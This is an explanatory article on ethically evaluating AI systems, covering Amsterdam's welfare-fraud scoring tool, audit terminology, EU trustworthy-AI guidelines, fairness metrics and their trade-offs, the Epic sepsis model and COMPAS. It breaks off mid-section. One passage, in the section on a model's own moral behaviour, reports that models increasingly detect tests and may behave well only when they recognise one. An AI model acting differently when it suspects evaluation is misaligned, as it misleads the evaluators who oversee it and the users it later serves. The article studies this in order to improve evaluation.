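# Evaluating whether AI systems are ethically sound: technical tests, effects on society and risk assessment

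## What does it mean to evaluate whether an AI system is ethically sound?

An ethical evaluation of an AI system is a systematic attempt to find out whether it is morally acceptable to build the system and use it for a given purpose. Companies evaluate their own products, public bodies evaluate software before they use it, and researchers, journalists and regulators examine systems from outside. They draw on technical tests of how the software performs, studies of its effects on people and society, and assessments of what might go wrong. "Ethically sound" means acceptable all things considered, so an evaluation also covers whether anyone should use software for the job at all.

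### One welfare tool and three kinds of evidence

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam tested a program called Smart Check on applications for welfare benefits. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, describes the program, which was meant to help staff decide which applications needed a closer look before the city paid out. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of data about each application, including the applicant's housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists who obtained the city's code and documents. Nobody was denied a benefit on the score alone, because one employee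 checked the flag, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

To check whether the program is accurate, a tester runs it on applications that people have already examined and counts how often it agrees with them. The city stated in the register that the program picked out suspect applications better than a staff member did. But the program had learned from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling of cases as "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. A program that scores well against such labels agrees with earlier caseworkers, who may have been wrong or prejudiced.

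An ethical evaluation also examines how a system affects people. Investigators in Amsterdam could demand an applicant's bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home, and Lighthouse Reports describes such investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatising. Accuracy figures don't measure this distress, so evaluators have to interview the people affected, as Amnesty International did in Denmark, where the authorities also use algorithms to look for benefits fraud. One person under investigation there compared it to "sitting at the end of the gun", according to the journalists' network GIJN. A single interview can't show how common that dread is, or how much of it comes from the algorithm rather than from fraud checks in general, so evaluators also need surveys, case records and some comparison with the old procedure.

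Risk assessment deals with failures that may never happen. Caseworkers might accept the program's flags out of habit, a tendency known as automation bias; Amsterdam wrote work instructions and trained staff to prevent it. Next year's applicants might also differ from the cases the program learned from. This was a real possibility, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only around 7 percent of beneficiaries. An assessor has to estimate how likely each failure is and how bad it would be, and then someone has to decide whether the residual risk (what remains after the precautions) is tolerable.

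The answers can differ, since a very accurate program could still send investigators into people's homes over trivial mistakes on a form. They also depend on one another, because an assessor has to know which harms matter before deciding what to measure. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, an account of several years of assessing algorithms for clients, Hasan, Brown and colleagues therefore put a broad ethical risk assessment before the narrower technical test for bias. They also estimate the risks of the closest alternative without AI. This seems right for Smart Check, because Amsterdam was already investigating applicants and its caseworkers had biases of their own.

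### The model, the system and the use

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. In Smart Check, it is a statistical formula, learned from past cases, that converts 15 facts into a score. The AI system is the model together with the software, data, people and rules through which an organisation uses it. In Smart Check, this includes the cut-off score of 0.56, the instructions on how far to trust a flag, and the investigator who comes to the door. Amsterdam could have reduced the number of people investigated by raising the cut-off, without retraining the model.

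Sun, Parker and colleagues (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found the terms "AI model" and "AI system" ambiguous, especially about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Evaluators concerned with ethics usually define the system more broadly, to include the people and institutions around the technology, which is what the word "sociotechnical" refers to.

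The boundary between a model and the system built on it has practical consequences. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, for producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In Italy, by contrast, the complaint concerned the model. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let the service return after its developer, OpenAI, added disclosures for users. This changed the system, but the personal data may well have remained embedded in the model.

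There is reason to expect the worst problems to lie outside the model. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) say that most serious failures of automated decision-making stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, meaning that the software did what its designers specified but the specification was bad. They therefore warn against automatically looking for a broken part to fix.

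A judgment that a system is ethically sound applies only to a particular use, and it doesn't carry over when the use changes. Suppose a welfare office used Smart Check's scores to find applicants who needed help with the form. The model and its error rate would be the same, but the only consequence of a false flag would now be a phone call to the applicant.

### Audits, assessments and certificates

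"Evaluation" is the general term for gathering and judging evidence about a system. The more specific terms come largely from product testing, where the standard reference for vocabulary is *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC).

An audit, in that vocabulary, means gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Hasan and colleagues reserve the word for work that is independent, serves the public or some other outside party, and ends in a finding of compliant or non-compliant. They call work that consultants do as a service to the organisation itself an "assessment". Much of what companies advertise as an AI audit would not meet this stricter definition.

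An impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom a system may affect and how, usually made before the system is used. Amsterdam carried out several for Smart Check, including one on data protection and one on human rights.

The standard defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though an assessment can also find that they aren't. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, so the assessment doesn't cover harms that no requirement addresses. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements. When the maker issues the statement itself, the standard calls it a "declaration". ISO's plain-language guide, *Conformity assessment*, explains that ISO publishes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so a company that wants one has to go to an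 outside body. Even a properly issued certificate only attests that a system meets the stated requirements, which isn't enough to show that the system is ethical.

None of these terms specifies who evaluates the system. In a first-party evaluation, the developer examines its own system, as Amsterdam did when it analysed Smart Check for bias. In a second-party evaluation, the developer or a customer engages the evaluator. A third-party evaluator is an independent outsider. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, take this to mean that the evaluator has no contractual relationship with the organisation under audit.

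Sources define "second-party" differently. The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses it for someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator, and counts a consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control as first-party. Hasan and colleagues would call the same consultant second-party. Readers who see "external audit" in a company's report should therefore find out who paid for the audit and who controlled its scope. Even an independent evaluator may have to rely on the organization it is evaluating. Lighthouse Reports designed its own tests of Smart Check, but European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the city ran part of the analysis and sent back totals.

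### From lists of principles to lists of questions

An auditor needs a standard to judge an AI system against. In the late 2010s governments, companies and universities published ethical principles for AI; Mökander and colleagues count more than 75 organisations that had done so. The documents broadly agreed on doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability. Few people object to these principles, but they are so general that an organisation can pick whichever ones justify what it already does, which Mökander and colleagues call "ethics shopping". Software developers also told interviewers that ethics mattered in principle but seemed remote from their daily work.

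The best-known attempt to close the gap is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, presented by an independent panel that the European Commission set up, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019). According to the panel, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and each of the three is necessary but not sufficient by itself (AI Standards Hub, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*). The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out what a system is for and why it reached a result.

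From these the panel derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page explains along these lines:

- **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance.** The organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
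- **Transparency.** People know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are, and they can get an explanation suited to them.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The organisation avoids unfair bias, makes the system accessible and involves the people it affects.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** The system benefits everyone, future generations included, and its makers consider other living beings.
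- **Accountability.** Someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people with a grievance can obtain redress.

The requirements call for different kinds of evidence. A laboratory can say a good deal about robustness and almost nothing about redress.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a questionnaire that organisations use to assess themselves. The panel published it after trialling a draft in the second half of 2019. Its questions are derived from broader principles. Respect for autonomy, for example, leads to the requirement of human agency and oversight, and the subsection on oversight includes a concrete question about whether the people overseeing the system have had specific training. Other questions concern a "stop button", users who rely on the system too much,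 and the risk of addiction. The panel recommends assessing fundamental rights beforehand and having a mixed team fill in the answers. Its examples of team members range from designers and data scientists to lawyers and management. They don't include people affected by the system, though a later part of the list covers stakeholder participation.

Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, object that ALTAI doesn't validate the claims people enter into it, and that many of its questions don't apply to a given system. They had assessed medical and environmental systems. A large part of the robustness questions concerned cyberattacks, but the devices they assessed weren't connected to the internet. The universal design questions suited products for the general public, while these systems served small groups of specialists. Vetter and colleagues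 have an interest in the comparison because they developed and use a rival process called Z-Inspection, but they acknowledge that ALTAI is a good starting point.

The complaint about irrelevant questions seems less serious, because the panel told organisations to use the questions that were relevant and add any that were missing. The complaint about validation is more serious. Amsterdam could truthfully have answered that it had procedures against over-reliance on Smart Check even if caseworkers still over-relied on it. The panel's disclaimer offers no guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. Those requirements had a longer influence than the questionnaire, since they also contributed to the EU's AI Act.

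### Ethics-based auditing

If self-assessment lacks validation, someone else can do the checking. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, define ethics-based auditing as a structured process of assessing an entity's behaviour "for consistency with relevant principles or norms". Mökander and colleagues specify "present or past" behaviour, which distinguishes such an audit from an impact assessment, which makes forecasts. The auditor may belong to the organisation, provided that the audit is independent of day-to-day management. The norms go beyond what the law requires.

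Mökander and Floridi distinguish three approaches, which auditors can combine. A functionality audit of Smart Check would look at the rationale for its decisions, such as why someone's benefit history should affect whether they are suspected. A code audit would review the source code. An impact audit would examine who was investigated and what the outcomes were.

Under this definition, a favourable result shows only consistency with the chosen principles. Mökander and colleagues let the organisation choose them, provided they are coherent and justifiable, and acknowledge that such an audit is neither good in itself nor enough to guarantee good outcomes. One could object that an organisation will choose principles that are easy to meet. They answer that it must announce and defend its choice in public, which helps only if somebody outside is paying attention.

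### Effects, conduct and the model's own behaviour

An audit can examine a person, a department or a technical system, and people arguing about whether "the AI" is ethical often switch between them. It helps to distinguish the system's effects, the organisation's conduct and the model's own moral behaviour.

Effects are what happens to people because the system is in use. Conduct is how the organisation behaved, including whether it looked for harms, consulted anyone, kept records and answered questions. Amsterdam's conduct compares well. It handed over its documentation when Lighthouse Reports asked, whereas Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. These differences don't show which city's applicants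 fared better, because an organisation's care, or lack of it, doesn't determine whether its system harms people.

The question of a model's own moral behaviour hardly arises for Smart Check, because it produces a number. It does arise for a chatbot that gives advice on a family quarrel, or for a software agent that can send messages and spend money. An evaluator can present such a model with situations and judge whether it deceives, helps with something cruel or overlooks harm to a third person. Unlike a test of Smart Check's scores, such a test can mislead if the model detects it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more commonly distinguish between a test and real use. The report warns that developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release, but the problem also affects tests of moral conduct, because a model that behaves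 well when it detects a test may behave differently with a customer.

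## What can technical tests show about accuracy and fairness?

Testing a program such as Smart Check against cases with known outcomes produces four counts, and most figures quoted about a program's accuracy or fairness are ratios of those counts. The ratios are easy to calculate, and most disagreements are about which one matters and whether the recorded outcome was the right thing to predict.

### Counting right and wrong answers

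Imagine 100 applications for a benefit. Investigators look into all of them and find a serious error in 10. A program had earlier flagged 20 of the applications, including 8 of the 10 with errors. A table of these results is known as a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| No serious error | 12 (false positives) | 78 (true negatives) | 90 |
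| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of real cases that the program catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the program flags, here 12 out of 90, or about 13 percent. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are right, here 8 out of 20, or 40 percent.

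An applicant with a correct form cares about the false positive rate, the share of correct forms that are flagged, and 13 percent may sound tolerable. Precision, the share of flagged forms that are faulty, matters to the investigator, who will find nothing wrong in six out of ten flagged files. Correct forms outnumber faulty ones nine to one, so even a fairly low false positive rate produces more false alarms than real finds.

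The base rate, or the share of applications that are faulty, is 10 percent. When the base rate is low, overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance. This program gets 86 of the 100 applications right, but a program that never flagged anyone would get 90 right.

### Cut-offs and calibration

Most such programs, including Smart Check, flag cases that score above a cut-off. Suppose the benefits office raises the cut-off so that the program flags 8 applications, 5 of them faulty. Precision rises to 63 percent and the false positive rate falls to 3 percent, but sensitivity drops to 50 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a faulty application compared with investigating an innocent applicant. Estimates of this sort of trade-off vary widely. For tools that predict reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that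 missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

To compare programs without choosing a cut-off, testers often report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a program halved every risk it reported, its AUC wouldn't change, though the reported risks would all be wrong. Testers therefore also check calibration, which means that among people assigned a 30 percent risk, about 30 percent should turn out to be real cases. Calibration isn't enough by itself either, because a program that assigned everyone the base rate would be well calibrated but wouldn't help in deciding whom to investigate.

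### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which is a test on data from somewhere other than where the developer built and checked the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

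*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the remaining figures from that study: a sensitivity of 33 percent, a false positive rate of 17 percent and a precision of 12 percent. At these rates, about 70 patients in every 1,000 stays would have sepsis. The model would catch 23 of them, miss 47 and raise nearly 160 false alarms. Hospitals had been using the model routinely without anyone recognising how often it was wrong. The review notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge from the ward how a model performs across a population.

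Part of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as accepting that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. The researchers objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which they considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest a further cause. The model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors tend to order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent predictive ability may have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

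The performance of the first version of the Epic sepsis model also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had cancer or several conditions at once, which are the hospitals that most need a working alarm. The problem is not limited to medicine. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, observe that AI systems often do worse in real use than in the laboratory, and suspect that this is partly because tests use simplified scenarios and cleaned-up data.

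Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Developers train it on each hospital's own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It performed better than the old version on the same patients, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

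The sites differed widely in ways that the good AUC figures do not show. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's cut-off. At each site's own cut-off, precision was between 13 and 26 percent. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient about to develop sepsis within 12 hours. The model is presumably meant to save lives, but Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether it did.

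### Missing data, changing data and small groups

In a robustness test, the tester alters or removes inputs in ways the program should handle, such as a typing error or a missing field, and looks for large changes in the output. The new sepsis model has a weakness of this kind. Its scores in the first hour were unreliable for patients who hadn't yet had a blood count, so Epic recommended discarding those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan, so Michigan's AUC of 0.82 doesn't measure how well the model works for them.

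Data can also change after release, because patients and record-keeping change over time and staff respond to the program. A sepsis alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis included those orders, so the alert could help create the record that later confirms it. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after each hospital introduced the new version, and found no significant difference. That is reassuring, but the old version's alerts were already running and could have had the same effect. Hospitals have good reason to repeat such tests regularly.

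Small groups cause a different difficulty. A tester who measures a rate r on n cases can give a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. It is roughly

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, had 1,850 patients with sepsis in the study. With a sensitivity of 60 percent, the confidence interval is 58 to 62 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful. Only 30 of those patients were Asian. If the model caught 60 percent of them, the interval would be 42 to 78 percent. Seven patients were in the "other" race category, for which the formula gives an interval of 24 to 96 percent, but it is unreliable with so few patients.

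Wong and colleagues audited the model for fairness and found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked each group's sepsis rate. This is decent evidence for the large groups but almost none for the group of seven patients, and a reader who sees only "no major differences" can't tell how strong the evidence is for each group. Testing combinations of traits, such as older Black women, makes the groups even smaller. Freiberger and Buchmann criticise current fairness audits for leaving such combinations out.

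### Predicting the wrong thing

A program can perform well in every hospital and still harm people because it predicts the wrong thing. American health systems use software to find patients with complicated illnesses for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It didn't use race as an input, and it scored patients by how much their medical care would cost in the coming year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for extra help.

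The product predicted cost quite well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues found that this happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The likely reasons include transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust, and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that removed the difference in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

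Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The health systems wanted a measure of need but used a product that measured spending. More testing against spending records would only have confirmed that the product worked. Obermeyer and colleagues detected the error by comparing the scores with other signs of illness, including blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia. At the same score, Black patients were sicker by each of these measures. Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" label had a similar weakness.

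The manufacturer had sensible reasons to predict cost. Sicker patients cost more on average, the programmes existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten leading products by how well they predicted cost. Cost would be a valid target if a health system only wanted to find expensive patients, and critics would then have to object to that aim. But cost was the wrong target for these programmes, because they offered care to people who needed it.

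To test how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Among the patients each model scored above the 97th percentile, 14.1 percent were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme that used the original product, but their review did little to reduce the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if enrolment had been random among people with similar scores.

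The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. Later work has looked for quicker ways to spot a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that, with a method called AEquity, a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of three candidate outcomes, though people still have to propose the candidates.

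### Measuring fairness between groups

Obermeyer and colleagues judged the product by whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. This was a choice, and researchers have proposed many other comparisons. The main ones differ in what has to be equal across groups:

| Measure | What has to be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity, or demographic parity | The share of people the program flags |
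| Predictive parity | Precision |
| Error rate balance, or equalised odds | Both the false positive rate and sensitivity |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity |
| Calibration within groups | The actual frequency of real cases at each score |

Statistical parity has an established use in US employment. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule", under which no group's acceptance rate should be less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If an employer accepts 25 percent of women, it should accept at least 20 percent of men.

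Other definitions concern individuals. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar results, so someone has to decide which people count as similar. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's result would be the same if they belonged to a different group. Testers can approximate this with pairs of profiles that are identical except for names associated with different ethnicities. But ethnicity affects more than a name, and Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination. A fuller test needs a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of a person's data, and the data alone generally can't show which causal model is right.

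Practitioners don't agree on a definition of fairness either. When Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed 14 experts, mostly from companies that build language software, some understood fairness as a form of statistical parity, some as counterfactual fairness and some as inclusiveness. Nine said it depends on what the system is used for.

### Why the measures conflict

It would be convenient to demand all of these at once. When base rates differ, simple arithmetic rules that out.

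Take a group of N people with base rate p. The program's true positives number N × p × TPR, and its false positives number N × (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Therefore

N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

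Chouldechova derived this relation for tools that predict reoffending, but it holds for any program that sorts people into flagged and unflagged. Apply it to two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and let precision and sensitivity be 80 percent in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
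| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Innocent people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as innocent people in group B, even if the program contains no prejudice. The difference arises because p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, while everything else on the right-hand side of the equation is the same.

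The false positive rates can be equalised, but then either sensitivity or precision will differ between the groups. To lower group A's rate to 5 percent at the same precision, the program would have to catch only 100 of the group's 500 real cases. Alternatively, the program could have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, but group B would then have 160 false positives and 160 true positives, and its precision would fall to 50 percent.

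The exceptions have little practical use. A program that never wrongly flagged anyone would have a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates. A program that flagged nobody would too, though its precision would be undefined.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They asked for calibration within each group, and also for real cases to get the same average score in both groups, and likewise for non-cases. A short calculation shows why this fails. Let y be the average score of real cases and x the average score of non-cases. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

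p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x.

If x and y are the same in both groups, this can hold for two different values of p only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means the program predicts perfectly. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so an agency can't avoid the conflict by replacing the software with human judgment.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. It then looked up who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results, counting medium and high scores together as a flag:

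| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that the tool's precision was about the same for both groups, meaning that flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the scores were well calibrated.

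Both sides had their figures broadly right. Chouldechova reanalysed the data and confirmed that COMPAS had roughly equal precision and unequal error rates. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, equal precision more or less entails unequal error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a data-processing mistake by ProPublica had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorted precision but barely changed the error rates. ProPublica had included too many reoffenders, which doesn't affect the false positive rate because that rate is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend.

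The disagreement was about which kind of equality matters, since the figures weren't really in dispute. A judge may reasonably want a flag to indicate the same chance of rearrest for every defendant, which equal precision provides. But defendants who will never be arrested again could reasonably object to facing a higher risk of detention because others in their group are rearrested more often. Chouldechova shows how the error rates affect punishment. If a court gave flagged defendants 12 months more than the others, Black defendants who weren't going to reoffend would on average serve 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, longer than White defendants who weren't going to reoffend. More data from Broward County wouldn't settle whether equal precision justifies those extra months, because that is a moral question.

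### Ways around the conflict

Some people think the impossibility results matter less than they seem to, partly because the context often favours a particular measure. Chouldechova considers statistical parity suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The consequences of being flagged also matter. US federal probation officers use a similar score to decide who gets extra support, so a false positive there may benefit the person flagged. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* makes a related point about medicine, where patient populations and the costs of errors vary between settings. This argument seems right, but choosing a measure by its consequences still means deciding whose errors matter most, and Broward County's judges and defendants might well have disagreed about that.

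Another reply is that approximate equality may be enough. Chouldechova found that letting precision differ modestly between groups allows a wide range of error rates, and in some cases prefers this solution. One way to do this is to use a different cut-off for each group, though that means treating two people with the same score differently because of their race. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap between groups. With the COMPAS base rates, a tool with a sensitivity of 65 percent and a false positive rate of 35 percent for everyone would have a precision of 66 percent for Black defendants and 54 percent for White defendants. Some people would accept that 12-point gap, but the 30-point gap in the example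 of groups A and B is much harder to dismiss.

The deepest reply is that the base rates may result from injustice. This can mean that the records are wrong. COMPAS predicts new offences, but the data record arrests, and Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured base rates will differ even if both groups offend at the same rate. This is again a problem of construct validity, and better data would help.

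A difference in base rates can also be recorded accurately but result from unfair treatment. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a disabled person who can't repay a loan because employers discriminate. A lender could have equal error rates for disabled and non-disabled customers and still pass on the employers' discrimination. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism of calibration and equalised odds in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, since a program can satisfy either one and still preserve a bias that is already in the outcomes. The lender can't change the base rate by testing its software more carefully, and it still has to decide today whom to lend to.

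Recent work on fairness testing has become more cautious about what the measures can do. In 2026 Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, reviewed how well they match the legal idea of discrimination for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts concluded that they can measure how many more men than women a hiring program selects, but not whether there is a good reason for the difference or how the program affects the women it rejects. She is also sceptical of programs that developers tune until a chosen measure comes out equal. She says there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. The institute now advises organisations to have a lawyer and someone who knows the field work with the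 data scientist. Weerts thinks a carefully built algorithm could work in some cases of fraud detection, but she wonders whether the money needed to do it properly would be better spent on preventing fraud.

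## How are effects on people and society measured?

To measure an AI system's effects, evaluators have to study people as well as software. A sepsis alarm, for example, can only save a patient if a doctor or nurse acts on it, and a hiring program's error rate doesn't show what happens to the people it rejects. Effects on one person during a phone call are fairly easy to measure, but effects on a country's politics are much harder, and some may be impossible to trace to any particular system.

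### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. At the capability layer, testers examine the software itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens when people use the system, including how well it works for different users and whether it has unintended effects on them. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

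Their main example is misinformation. Testers can measure, without involving users, how often a model gets facts wrong. To measure whether users believe the errors, testers need experiments with people, because belief depends on who the users are and on details such as whether the text is labelled as AI-made. Whether the public loses trust in the news also depends on fact-checkers and on how people share information, which an experiment with individual users would leave out.

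The framework borrows from safety engineering. Engineers once tested components one at a time and added up the results to judge the safety of the whole system. This method is unsuitable when people and software can interact in many ways, because harm can arise even if every component works. Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time, and the boundaries between them are gradual.

Most evaluators work only at the first layer, capability. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that of the evaluations of generative AI their team knew of up to October 2023, 85.6 percent concerned capability, 9.1 percent human interaction and 5.3 percent systemic impact. The collection wasn't exhaustive, but the imbalance is probably too large to result from how the team searched. Part of the reason may be that a tester can run a capability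 test on a computer in hours, while a study of users can take months.

### Categories of social impact

The layers tell an evaluator where to look for harm. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, list what to look for. They drew up their categories in workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and thirty more researchers helped to develop them at a conference. One list covers a "base system", meaning a system with no predetermined application, and the other covers people and society:

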